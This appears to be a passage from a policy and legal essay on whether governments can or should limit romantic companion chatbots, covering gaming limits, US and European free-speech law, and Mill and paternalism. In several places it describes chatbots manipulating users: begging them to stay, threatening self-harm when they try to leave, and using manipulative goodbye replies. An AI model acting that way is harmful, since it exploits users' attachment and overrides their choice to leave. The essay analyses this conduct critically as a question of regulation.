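No comparable study of Russia's ban on "childfree" propaganda exists, and there is no sign so far that the ban has reversed the decline in births. Russia recorded about 1.22 million births in 2024, the fewest since 1999, but the ban took effect only in late November of that year. Babies conceived after that would not have been due until late summer 2025.

Russia's statistics agency, Rosstat, stopped publishing monthly birth figures in 2025, which makes any change harder to see. The ban also began everywhere in the country at once, during a war that has kept hundreds of thousands of men away from home. Even with complete figures, researchers would have no unaffected region for comparison.

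### Limits on gaming

China's limits on gaming are a closer precedent for rules against emotional dependence, because they target compulsive use. From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, analysed about seven billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles. They counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in the 11 weeks before the 2019 limits and 0.88% in the 11 weeks after, which made the odds of heavy play 1.14 times as high. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling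 would matter in practice, and Belgium, Poland and Sweden had larger rises without such limits. The study therefore found no reduction in heavy play, though the rise gives no reason to think the limits backfired.

However, the data did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time spent on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in this data, a modest rise in play among adults would have hidden the drop even if every child in China had stopped playing. The data also came only from games made with Unity, a toolkit popular with small studios. Children whom Tencent turned away may have moved to those games.

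Researchers who asked children directly got a different result. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of about 11 and reported that 93.6% complied with the 2021 limits. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed 459 rural adolescents for a year and grouped them by their scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire.

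| Study | Players | Hours a week before or at the start | Hours a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendle and colleagues, 2019 limits | All ages | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Zendle and colleagues, 2021 limits | All ages | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 limits | Children | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 limits | Adolescents with high addiction scores | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 limits | Other adolescents | 2.7 | 2.4 |

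Children who knew the limit had a reason to understate how much they played, so their answers may be too favourable. Yang and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by the limits, and they sent their first questionnaire in September 2021, after the stricter limits had begun. People chosen for their high scores also tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. The limits probably did reduce children's play, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

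Playing less did not clearly make the children better off. Among adolescents with high addiction scores, weekly play fell by a quarter, but social anxiety did not fall significantly. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that minors tend to spend the time on short videos instead. Some get around the limits by using a relative's phone or identity card, or by buying an adult's account.

In 2011, South Korea imposed a curfew that barred online game companies from serving children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey data that suggested the curfew did not reduce play, though that analysis too relied on young people's accounts of themselves. South Korea abolished the rule in 2021 because it was outdated and largely ineffective, according to Yang and colleagues.

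### One programme for everyone, or a partner for each user

A soap opera tells everyone the same story, so a censor can change it for the whole audience by cutting one scene. A companion chatbot writes its replies during a private conversation, so officials cannot approve them in advance as Hollywood's censors approved scripts. They can test the chatbot with sample messages, but to learn what it tells a particular user they would have to read that user's conversations. The postal inspectors who opened private letters under the Comstock Act are a closer parallel than the film censors.

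Television may also influence people differently from chatbots. Brazilian viewers knew that their neighbours were watching the same small, prosperous families, which may have made such families seem normal. A private chatbot has no shared audience, but unlike a soap opera, it can respond to a user's own doubts about marriage.

The comparison holds better when a company gives all its characters the same attitude. If it trained them to praise single life, one decision could reach millions of people, much as a scriptwriter's could. But nobody has shown that any company does this.

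### Changing minds or replacing a partner

The Brazilian soap operas seem to have persuaded women to want fewer children. The usual worry about companion chatbots is that a user who has a virtual boyfriend will not look for a human one. A chatbot could have this effect without mentioning marriage or children, so we can learn little about it from evidence that television persuades people.

Bailey's study seems closer because it also concerns people losing access to a product, though losing the pill affects births more directly than losing a chatbot. A couple who cannot get the pill may conceive within months without changing anything else. A woman who loses her chatbot has to meet someone, want to stay with him and decide to have a child, and any of these steps may fail.

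Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule ends the AI romances of one million single women in China, and one in ten of them then starts a human relationship that she would not otherwise have had. If a quarter of those relationships produce a child within five years, that would mean 25,000 extra births. The average of 5,000 a year equals about 0.06% of China's 7.92 million births in 2025. A government could get a larger result by assuming that far more women would find partners, but it would have no direct evidence for that.

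### Adults and minors

Studies of gaming limits are relevant to China's ban on virtual partners for minors and to New York's second law. They are much less useful for predicting the effects of state restrictions on adults, who have their own phones, money and identity documents.

The main lesson about minors is that they can get around age limits by using an adult's account. A boy can play a game on his grandmother's account without much trouble, but he would find it harder to share a companion chatbot with her because it would remember what each of them had said. He would probably want his own account, and she could help him pass the age check once. New York requires an age-check method that is hard to get around, but even a good check may not reveal who uses the account afterwards.

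If a rule for minors is meant to protect children, researchers should judge it by whether children harm themselves less, sleep better and feel less distressed. Hours of use are only a rough substitute for these measures. The number of births is irrelevant to that aim, so the failure of old population policies is no argument against protecting children from harmful chatbots.

### Ideas and product design

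Russia's law restricts an opinion about how to live, while many chatbot rules restrict how a product works. China's requirement to let users leave easily, for example, doesn't stop a character from praising childlessness, so calling it censorship would be misleading. Such a rule could also have a measurable effect, since manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting longer in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

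The distinction does not hold when a law forbids particular statements. A chatbot's words are a large part of the product, so New York cannot stop a chatbot from acting as a teenager's boyfriend without controlling what it says. The history of censorship is more relevant to such laws, particularly how vague rules tend to make companies remove too much.

The Chinese gaming limits shut minors out when their time is up, while the weaker companion rules only remind adults of the time after two hours. If it is unclear how well a compulsory limit works, there is little reason to expect much from a reminder, though it may still help someone who has lost track of time.

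### How easily users can switch

Bailey explains that bans on selling the pill worked better than the same bans on condoms because the pill was hard to make illegally and a woman could not check whether a black-market pill was safe or effective. A chatbot is much easier to replace. A user can often copy its instructions and saved messages to another service, and can tell within minutes whether the new version sounds right. Some Chinese users copied their chat histories this way after the July closures.

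People can turn to foreign services, although those in China may need a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Users can also download a language model and run it on a home computer. No company can then withdraw the model or add a reminder, and no regulator can easily see how it behaves.

Switching takes effort, though, so not everyone will do it. A model that runs at home needs a fairly powerful computer, and it may not sound like the partner the user lost. The American sales bans raised births even though some doctors ignored them, so a rule can have an effect without stopping everyone.

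The people most attached to their chatbots are probably the most likely to switch, so a strict ban could drive them to services with no crisis protocol and no one to call if they talk about suicide. A rule that only makes it easier to say goodbye to a chatbot gives them little reason to switch.

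## Can a government lawfully limit what a chatbot says about love?

An American state can probably require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but probably cannot stop one from telling an adult "I love you". Whether a state can stop a chatbot from saying this to a child is uncertain. European governments have more freedom to restrict such speech if they can show that the restriction is proportionate. In China, no court can strike down the Measures for violating freedom of speech.

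The American dispute is about the First Amendment, which forbids the government, but not private companies, to abridge the freedom of speech. Character.AI may ban romance from its own service for any reason, but a legislature that orders the company to do so may have to defend the order in court.

### Whose words are they?

These disputes are about the rights of the people who develop and use chatbots; nobody seriously claims that a chatbot has rights of its own. FIRE, a nonprofit that defends free speech, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that a chatbot's replies carry the expression of both the developer who trained it and the user who guides it. If a user on Character.AI invents a devoted surgeon and the surgeon says "I love you", the line reflects the user's character and the company's choices about training and limits, so a law against it would restrict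 both the user and the company.

Listeners may also have a right to hear the chatbot. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) considers this the strongest argument for protection. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the rights of the person receiving the mail. Barthold infers that people also have a right to receive ideas from a machine. The propaganda in the 1965 case, however, was written by people.

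The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the families suing Character.AI, replies that a language model strings words together by probability, without the human intention that expression requires. Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and the law still protects his paintings. The two sides disagree about how much human choice must lie behind each sentence.

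In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that some First Amendment protection may apply but expects it to be weak. Thayer argues that people use social media to debate with their neighbours, while a chatbot only answers one user's prompts and is no more a public square than a child's diary. The diary comparison does little to support weak protection, since few people would want the government to edit diaries.

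The case for treating a chatbot's replies as speech seems stronger, because otherwise the First Amendment would not stop a state from ordering every chatbot to praise the governor.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

If a chatbot's replies are speech, a state may still restrict them, but how closely judges examine the state's reasons will depend on the kind of law.

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing suicides, and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Few laws meet this standard. A law that favours one opinion on a subject over another is the hardest to defend.

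A law that restricts speech regardless of its content faces intermediate scrutiny. It must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't restrict speech usually needs only a rational basis, which is easy to show.

Suppose one state limits teenagers to an hour a day with any chatbot, and another forbids chatbots to tell teenagers that they love them. The first law might restrict far more conversation, but it has a better chance of getting intermediate scrutiny because it applies regardless of what the chatbot says.

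### What the Garcia ruling decided

The best-known ruling on chatbot speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her as writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She said the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive that output.

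Conway also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design, such as the missing age check, and not the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman, a law professor, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That is a good objection if the alleged defect is a character that begs users to stay, but it is less convincing for a missing age check, because a company could add an age check without changing the dialogue.

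Conway left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, although the Tech Justice Law Project summarises the ruling as finding that they are not. FIRE wanted an appeals court to answer the question immediately, but the parties settled in January 2026 before any had done so. Because Conway is a trial judge, the ruling does not bind other courts.

### The Supreme Court cases each side uses

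*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the best precedent for chatbot companies. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, as books do, and that interactivity makes no difference. It said a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". It also rejected California's studies, which showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression.

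Like the games in *Brown*, a companion chatbot has characters and dialogue, and the evidence that it harms children is mostly correlations and personal accounts. But those games followed scripts that people had written, and they didn't remember a lonely child's secrets and bring them up the next day. A court could decide that these differences make the comparison too weak.

Both sides cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies remove or rank posts. The majority said that a company expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what people see. Barthold argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and set limits on replies. However, the Court expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett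 asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves such decisions to an AI. Conway relied on Barrett's opinion, which was not a ruling of the Court.

*Moody* also made it harder to bring a facial challenge, which contests a whole law at once. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A company can instead bring an as-applied challenge, contesting only what the law does to its own product.

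States rely most on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court used intermediate scrutiny to uphold Texas's age checks for pornography sites. Thayer takes the decision to mean that if a state may restrict something offline, it may use ordinary means such as age checks to restrict it online. Barthold thinks it covers only material that is obscene for minors, which states could already lawfully keep from them. Barthold's reading fits the facts of the case better, and under it the decision would not cover an affectionate conversation, which is not obscene.

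The most recent of these decisions is *Chiles v. Salazar*, from 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on "conversion therapy", treatment meant to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating medical treatment. Howe (2026) explains in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that eight of the nine justices held that the ban, as applied to a therapist who only talks, restricts speech based on viewpoint. They sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny.

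*Chiles* weakens the argument that a state can avoid the First Amendment by calling a harmful conversation "treatment" or "conduct". The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* criticises the decision for weakening states' power to protect children. But Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law restricting a subject without taking a side on it would raise "a different and more difficult question". A state might argue that its chatbot law is neutral in this way.

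### Rulings on children and social media in 2026

Appeals courts have recently ruled more favorably for states, though partly for procedural reasons. In June the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, which requires parents' consent before children under 16 can use many social media services. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, Clay, Batchelder and Ritz (2026) each wrote an opinion, and Ritz dissented. Judge Clay called the consent requirement "a marginal burden", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored*. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reports that Clay also said NetChoice, the trade association that sued, was not the right party to assert children's rights. Because Judge Batchelder agreed only with the result, Clay's reasoning carries less weight than a majority opinion would. In *Flawed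 Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) thinks a higher court should overturn the decision.

In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's facial challenge to a similar Georgia law, which also requires platforms to verify every user's age. According to the extracts in Reason, NetChoice had not even given the judges a full list of its members that the law covers. The judges therefore could not compare the law's lawful and unlawful applications. They did not hold that Georgia may impose these requirements, so a company with better evidence might still win.

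The August order on California's SB 976 comes closer to the question about chatbots. The law requires a parent's consent before a service shows a child a feed based on the child's own data. Meta, TikTok and Google brought as-applied challenges and asked a federal trial court to block that requirement. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rejected their request. The judge reasoned that a company makes a moral judgment when it removes hate speech, but conveys no opinion about cats when it shows cat videos to a person who watches them. The judge described such a feed as "merely a mirror" of the user's interests.

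The order would better support limits on how a chatbot uses a child's data than a ban on declarations of love. A state could argue that a companion trained to please each user is a mirror too, but a chatbot composes new sentences, while a feed arranges other people's videos. A company that decides whether its characters may fall in love also makes something like the moral judgment that the judge considered expressive.

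Federal judges have blocked social media laws in other states. In December 2025, one blocked an Arkansas law against features that social media companies know can have harmful effects (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). In February 2026, another blocked Virginia's limits on minors' use of social media (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). Both rulings were preliminary, but they suggest that a state cannot be confident that judges will accept a restriction just because it concerns design or protects children.

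### No test case yet

Nobody appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court so far. Companies may not want to be seen defending chatbots that romance children.

In the nearest case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026 to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that turn images of clothed people into realistic nudes. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed. A company that wants to stop New York's second companion law before it takes effect would have to act quickly.

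The federal government could also sue. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the ABA Journal.

### A compelled reminder

The easiest of New York's rules to defend is the required notice that a chatbot is not human, because it states a plain, undisputed fact. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, but courts let governments require businesses to disclose such facts if this isn't too burdensome.

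Barthold would apply this lenient treatment only to disclosures that concern a commercial transaction and prevent deception. Discussing a Florida bill, Barthold doubts that children think chatbots are human. Barthold says a weekly notice might be acceptable but an hourly one would be too much. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* also criticises AI reminders, along with age checks and time limits.

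A notice at the start of a conversation would probably survive a legal challenge, because it takes a second to read and tells users that the companion is artificial. Repeating it every three hours is a little harder to justify. It would be especially hard to justify if the state's aim were to prevent attachment, because users can become attached to a companion they know is artificial.

California's break reminder for minors is legally riskier. "You should take a break" is advice, and Barthold objects that the state is making companies voice its own opinion. In November 2025 a judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the platforms' health effects (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice (2026) cites *Chiles* in its complaint against Minnesota's warning labels for social media, and has since sued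 over similar labels in California and New York. A break reminder has a better chance in court than those labels because it makes no disputed medical claim.

### A ban on claiming a relationship with a minor

New York's rule that a chatbot may not imply a personal relationship with a minor depends entirely on what the chatbot says, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. The rule also looks one-sided, because the chatbot may say "I am not your girlfriend" but not "I am your girlfriend". A court that followed *Chiles* closely might call this viewpoint discrimination. New York could answer that it is regulating what a product says about itself, not taking a side in a debate about love.

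Protecting children's lives and health is a compelling interest, but the state must also show that this restriction is necessary. The justices in *Brown* would probably have found the evidence on companion chatbots too weak. A narrower law would be more likely to be upheld. Even Barthold accepts that states can probably bar chatbots from having erotic conversations with minors or trying to persuade them to commit suicide.

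New York's law covers much more, including friendship, and it restricts adults who haven't passed an age check. In *Paxton*, Texas could make adults prove their age because it was entitled to keep the pornography from minors, so New York would first have to show that it may keep a chatbot's expressions of affection from minors.

Thayer advises legislators to require accounts, age checks and parental controls for all chatbots instead of restricting particular content. Thayer compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which the owner may have to fence because it attracts children. Judges would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules. But the rules would also affect a child who only wants help with algebra, and a parent who gave permission could let the romance continue.

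So a ban limited to sexual role play with minors would probably survive a court challenge, and one that also covered non-sexual romance might. New York's version, which also covers friendship, is more likely to fail unless courts decide that chatbots' replies deserve less protection than other speech.

### The same ban for adults

No American state forbids a chatbot from telling an age-verified adult that it is their partner. Such a law would face the same strict scrutiny, and the state could not argue that the people it covers are too young to decide for themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. An adult's private conversation with an affectionate chatbot has at least as good a claim to protection.

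The evidence of harm to adults would not justify the ban either, since nobody has shown that these relationships generally hurt them. A legislature that wanted more marriages would have an even weaker case, because it would be suppressing words that might make people content to stay single. It could encourage marriage in other ways, such as by making housing cheaper.

A state could still act against a company that uses a chatbot to deceive adults, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. It also protects commercial speech less than other speech, and a character that threatens to leave unless the user renews a subscription is speaking about a transaction. A law against such threats would leave companies free to offer romance.

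### The European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the EU. Article 8 protects private life, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. Governments may limit both rights if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and is "necessary in a democratic society". In practice, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the limit is proportionate. Unlike American courts, it has no fixed levels of scrutiny.

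The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on a relationship with a chatbot, but its older cases suggest how it might. It gives governments considerable freedom to protect children. In *Handyside* (1976), it accepted Britain's seizure of a handbook for schoolchildren that contained frank advice about sex. It can also require governments to protect children. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), it ruled against Finland because Finnish law gave the police no way to identify the person who had placed a dating advertisement in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. A ban on chatbot romance with minors would therefore be easier to defend in Europe than in the United States.

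Adults have a stronger claim to be left alone. In *Dudgeon* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights held that Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men violated the right to respect for private life, even though many people there found such relationships offensive. That case concerned relationships between people, and judges may be less willing to protect an attachment to a commercial product.

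The Court has also considered the birth rate as a reason for censorship. In *Bayev* (2017), it ruled against Russia's ban on promoting homosexuality to minors, which the government had defended partly on demographic grounds. The judges did not see how the ban could raise births, and said population growth depended on factors such as prosperity and access to childcare. A European government that banned AI partners to raise births could expect a similar ruling.

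### Why Chinese courts offer no such check

China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law or a ministry's rules for breaching it. The national legislature and its standing committee supervise enforcement of the constitution, and the State Council can annul ministries' rules. The constitution also bars citizens from using their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society.

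A company can take the CAC to court over a particular fine and argue that officials misapplied the Measures, but it can't ask the judges to annul Article 8(5) for restricting too much speech. A user who lost an AI boyfriend in July has an even weaker case, since the company, not the state, closed the service. Citizens may ask the standing committee to review a rule, but they can't force it to do so.

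Public comment is the more practical way to influence the rules, since the CAC dropped several draft provisions that critics had attacked. But officials chose which objections to accept, and nobody could appeal their choice.

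## When is a state justified in limiting romantic attachment to AI?

Under the main moral theories, a state may protect children from chatbot romances and stop companies from manipulating adults into staying in them. The theories differ on whether it may intervene when adults depend on a chatbot partner without having been manipulated, and they differ even more when the adults are content. Low birth rates are a legitimate public concern but a weak reason to restrict anyone's AI partner.

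Four invented cases help to test the theories:

- A fifteen-year-old has a chatbot boyfriend who says he loves her.
- The thirty-year-old woman introduced earlier is content with her chatbot partner, whose provider has always been honest with her.
- A forty-year-old man has stopped seeing his friends so that he can talk to his chatbot girlfriend. He has tried to cut down and failed, though the app does nothing to hold him.
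- A woman wants to end her AI relationship, but the character begs her to stay and threatens to hurt itself whenever she tries.

### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason or plead with him, but not force or punish him.

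On this view, the state must leave the contented woman alone, because her relationship wrongs nobody and no one has deceived her. Mill feared the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, and people with AI partners already feel pressure from public opinion. The users interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* described hiding their relationships from friends and family, who might call them delusional.

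One objection is that the man's dependence also affects other people. His friends have lost him, and if he has children, they may be losing him too. Mill accepted that society may step in when someone breaks a definite duty to another person, but he thought it should punish the breach and not the habit behind it. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but he would not punish anyone simply for being drunk. By the same reasoning, a court could act against the man for neglecting his children, whatever the cause, but not for preferring a chatbot to his friends.

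Mill allowed some interference with people who endanger themselves. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the passer-by should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. Someone who has been talking to a chatbot until four in the morning might be in such a state for an hour or two. But being in love cannot be enough by itself, because the state could then overrule anyone who had recently fallen in love.

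Mill gave the state more power over sellers. People who sell alcohol profit when customers drink too much, and Mill called their interest in encouraging this "a real evil" that justifies special restrictions on them. A company that earns more from longer chatbot conversations has a similar interest. But Mill opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get and limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation. His reasoning would allow a state to forbid chatbots from pleading with users who try to leave, but not to ration romantic chatbots.

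Mill's principle covers only adults. He wrote that the young "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury". That permits a ban on AI partners for minors, but it doesn't show that a ban is the best protection. Ambrose (2026), writing for an American technology think tank in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, would leave more to parents. Ambrose proposes better parental controls and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's, and opposes blanket bans and age checks for every user. Mill would not have left the matter entirely to parents, since he thought the state should supervise their power over their children. For example, he wanted the state to make parents educate their children.

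### Protecting adults from themselves

Paternalists think that a person's own good is sometimes a sufficient reason to interfere. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the one interfering believes it will make them better off.

A law that restricts only companies can still be paternalistic towards users. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. A ban on selling AI partners to adults would also be impure paternalism, at least towards users who know what they are getting.

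Soft paternalists interfere only when a person's choice may not be voluntary. In the version Dworkin attributes to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, others may give the person information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must then respect the person's choice if it is voluntary. Hard paternalists would sometimes overrule even a voluntary and informed choice.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft paternalist's test as whether the person chose in "a substantially voluntary way". This is difficult to judge for the dependent man, who opens the app freely every evening but wishes he didn't. If officials treat his dependence as proof that he isn't choosing voluntarily, they can overrule him indefinitely, and soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism.

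It may be easier to ask whether the dependent man is failing by his own standards. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgments that are mistaken within a person's own outlook from those that are mistaken only by an outside standard. The dependent man wants his friends back, so his evenings with the chatbot are a mistake by his own standards, while the content woman's would be a mistake only by someone else's.

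Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction about design. Offering a cigarette to smokers who are trying to quit gives them what they want in the moment but undermines their deeper wish to stop. A companion app could instead let the man set a nightly limit and then enforce it. By Dworkin's definition, this would not be paternalism towards him, because he would have consented.

A hard paternalist could go further and make the content woman give up her partner, but only if this would leave her better off, which the evidence does not show. Some philosophers would reject the policy even if it made her better off, because they think running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. Followers of Immanuel Kant object that overruling a rational adult treats her as a means to her own good.

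Mill based his principle on people's long-term interests rather than an abstract right to liberty. Dworkin's *Paternalism* argues that such reasoning can establish only a presumption against interference, not an absolute bar. Strong new evidence that AI partners harm adults might therefore oblige a follower of Mill to reconsider whether the state may limit their use.

Many existing rules are much milder than a ban. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects what people do, without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Sunstein counts reminders and warnings as nudges, so China's two-hour reminder is one. A nudge is supposed to help people towards goals they already have. A pop-up telling the dependent man how long he has been talking does this, but one urging the content woman to find a husband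 would not.

### Manipulation and consent

The usual reason for leaving an adult's relationship alone is that the adult chose it. If a chatbot manipulates someone into staying, their staying is poor evidence of what they want. A state that stops the manipulation protects that person's autonomy without having to decide whether AI romance is good for them.

Manipulation is hard to define exactly. In *Are We Still Rational Persons?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) use Susser and colleagues' definition of it as hidden influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making. A company that secretly trained its characters to sound hurt when users were loneliest would be manipulating them by this definition.

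The character that begs the woman to stay fits less well, because she can see what it is doing. But it presses her to continue after she has said she wants to stop, and as far as anyone knows its distress is fictional. A law that protects her choice should therefore cover open pressure as well as hidden tricks. It need not cover every sign of affection, since "I missed you" may be part of a story the user enjoys.

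Xin and colleagues would go much further. They argue that companion chatbots gradually wear down users' autonomy by remembering them, always being available and comforting them at low moments. Because this risk builds up over months, they say, telling users once that they are talking to an AI does not address it. They recommend treating any adult as potentially vulnerable, and propose cooling-off periods, limits on late-night use and referrals to human help.

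These measures might help the dependent man, but the reasoning behind them weakens the content woman's position. If officials may discount any choice made under a chatbot's influence, she cannot prove that she is choosing freely, and they could even treat her contentment as a symptom. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that strong intervention could hurt people who benefit from companions. For the United States, they suggest starting with narrower rules, such as bans on manipulative dialogue and on holding back users who want to leave.

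Even an honest company has a lot of power over someone who loves its product. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) argues that a relationship sustained by corporate policy and continued payments is a subscription, not a bond tested by time. Cheong opposes letting people marry AI systems but thinks the law should offer targeted protections to people in intimate relationships with them. One such protection could be a duty to give notice before a shutdown, which would protect the contented woman's attachment instead of limiting it.

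### May a state prefer human love?

Suppose a woman is content with her AI partner and nobody has deceived or harmed her, but officials believe a human partner would give her a better life. According to liberal neutrality, the state may not act on that belief. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* examines Gerald Gaus's argument, which starts from the premises that coercion is wrong unless justified and that political power is always coercive. The woman has no reason to accept "human love is better" as a justification. A neutral state could still protect children and punish deception, because it can justify those rules without ranking kinds of love.

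Perfectionists disagree. They base their politics on an objective account of a good life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Joseph Raz combined this view with liberalism in *The Morality of Freedom*. According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, by Robert George, Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue morally worthwhile ends. But Raz also accepted a version of Mill's principle. He thought the law may discourage victimless immoral conduct without coercion, but should not criminalize it.

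A government that followed Raz could pay for clubs and relationship counselling, or teach teenagers what to expect from a partner. It could not punish the woman who is content with her chatbot, and it would have trouble justifying a ban on it.

Whether the state should discourage AI romance at all depends on what it lacks. Cheong points out that marriage joins families, creates obligations among many people and makes each partner vulnerable to the other. A chatbot offers little of this. But the woman's alternative to a chatbot may be having nobody, rather than a good marriage. A perfectionist who values companionship might even support subsidising chatbots for isolated widowers.

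In *Liberal Neutrality, State Perfectionism and Confucianism*, Huang Yong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, treats Confucianism as a form of perfectionism. He thinks both sides in the Western debate have overlooked a mistake in the liberal view of how the state should deal with conduct that affects others. Perfectionists accept that view and disagree with liberals only about conduct that affects no one but the person concerned. Huang thinks Confucianism has most to contribute on conduct that affects others. Someone applying a Confucian approach to chatbots might ask how the woman treats her parents and friends, as well as whether her evenings are good for her.

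### Two approaches, Chinese and American

Xin's comparison of Chinese and American rules also centres on relationships. Xin calls the American approach "procedural defence". The law requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs that they may be suicidal, but otherwise lets users decide how close to get and live with the results. Xin calls the Chinese approach "value embedding", because it requires companies to build concern for users' health and real relationships into the product.

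Some of Xin's best evidence comes from what California removed from its first companion law. The original bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and legislators deleted the clause. They also dropped mandatory outside audits, which business groups had opposed.

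A good argument for the Chinese approach is that every companion chatbot reflects somebody's values. If the state sets none, the company will choose them, and it may favour whatever keeps people talking. The contented woman makes her choices within a design she had no part in. Xin adds that value embedding spares people from coping alone with addiction and social withdrawal.

Mill did not apply his harm principle to societies he called "backward", where he thought despotism was legitimate if it improved them. A modern liberal would have to drop that exception before recommending the principle to China.

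But officials have interests and prejudices too. A rule that protects "real relationships" lets officials decide which relationships matter and how much solitude is healthy. Xin concedes that people's values conflict, that it is hard to balance protection against autonomy, and that neither approach has yet proved effective.

Other Chinese critics object for different reasons. Dong and Wang propose considering users' mental state, which could mean more protection for adults like the dependent man. Li Linlin's complaint about being forced apart from her AI boyfriend is closer to Mill's objection, although a company separated them.

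The contrast is less sharp than when Xin drew it. Officials have since softened the Chinese rules for adults, and the second New York and California laws also build values into the product, at least for minors. The contrast still largely holds for adults who have proved their age.

### More births as a reason

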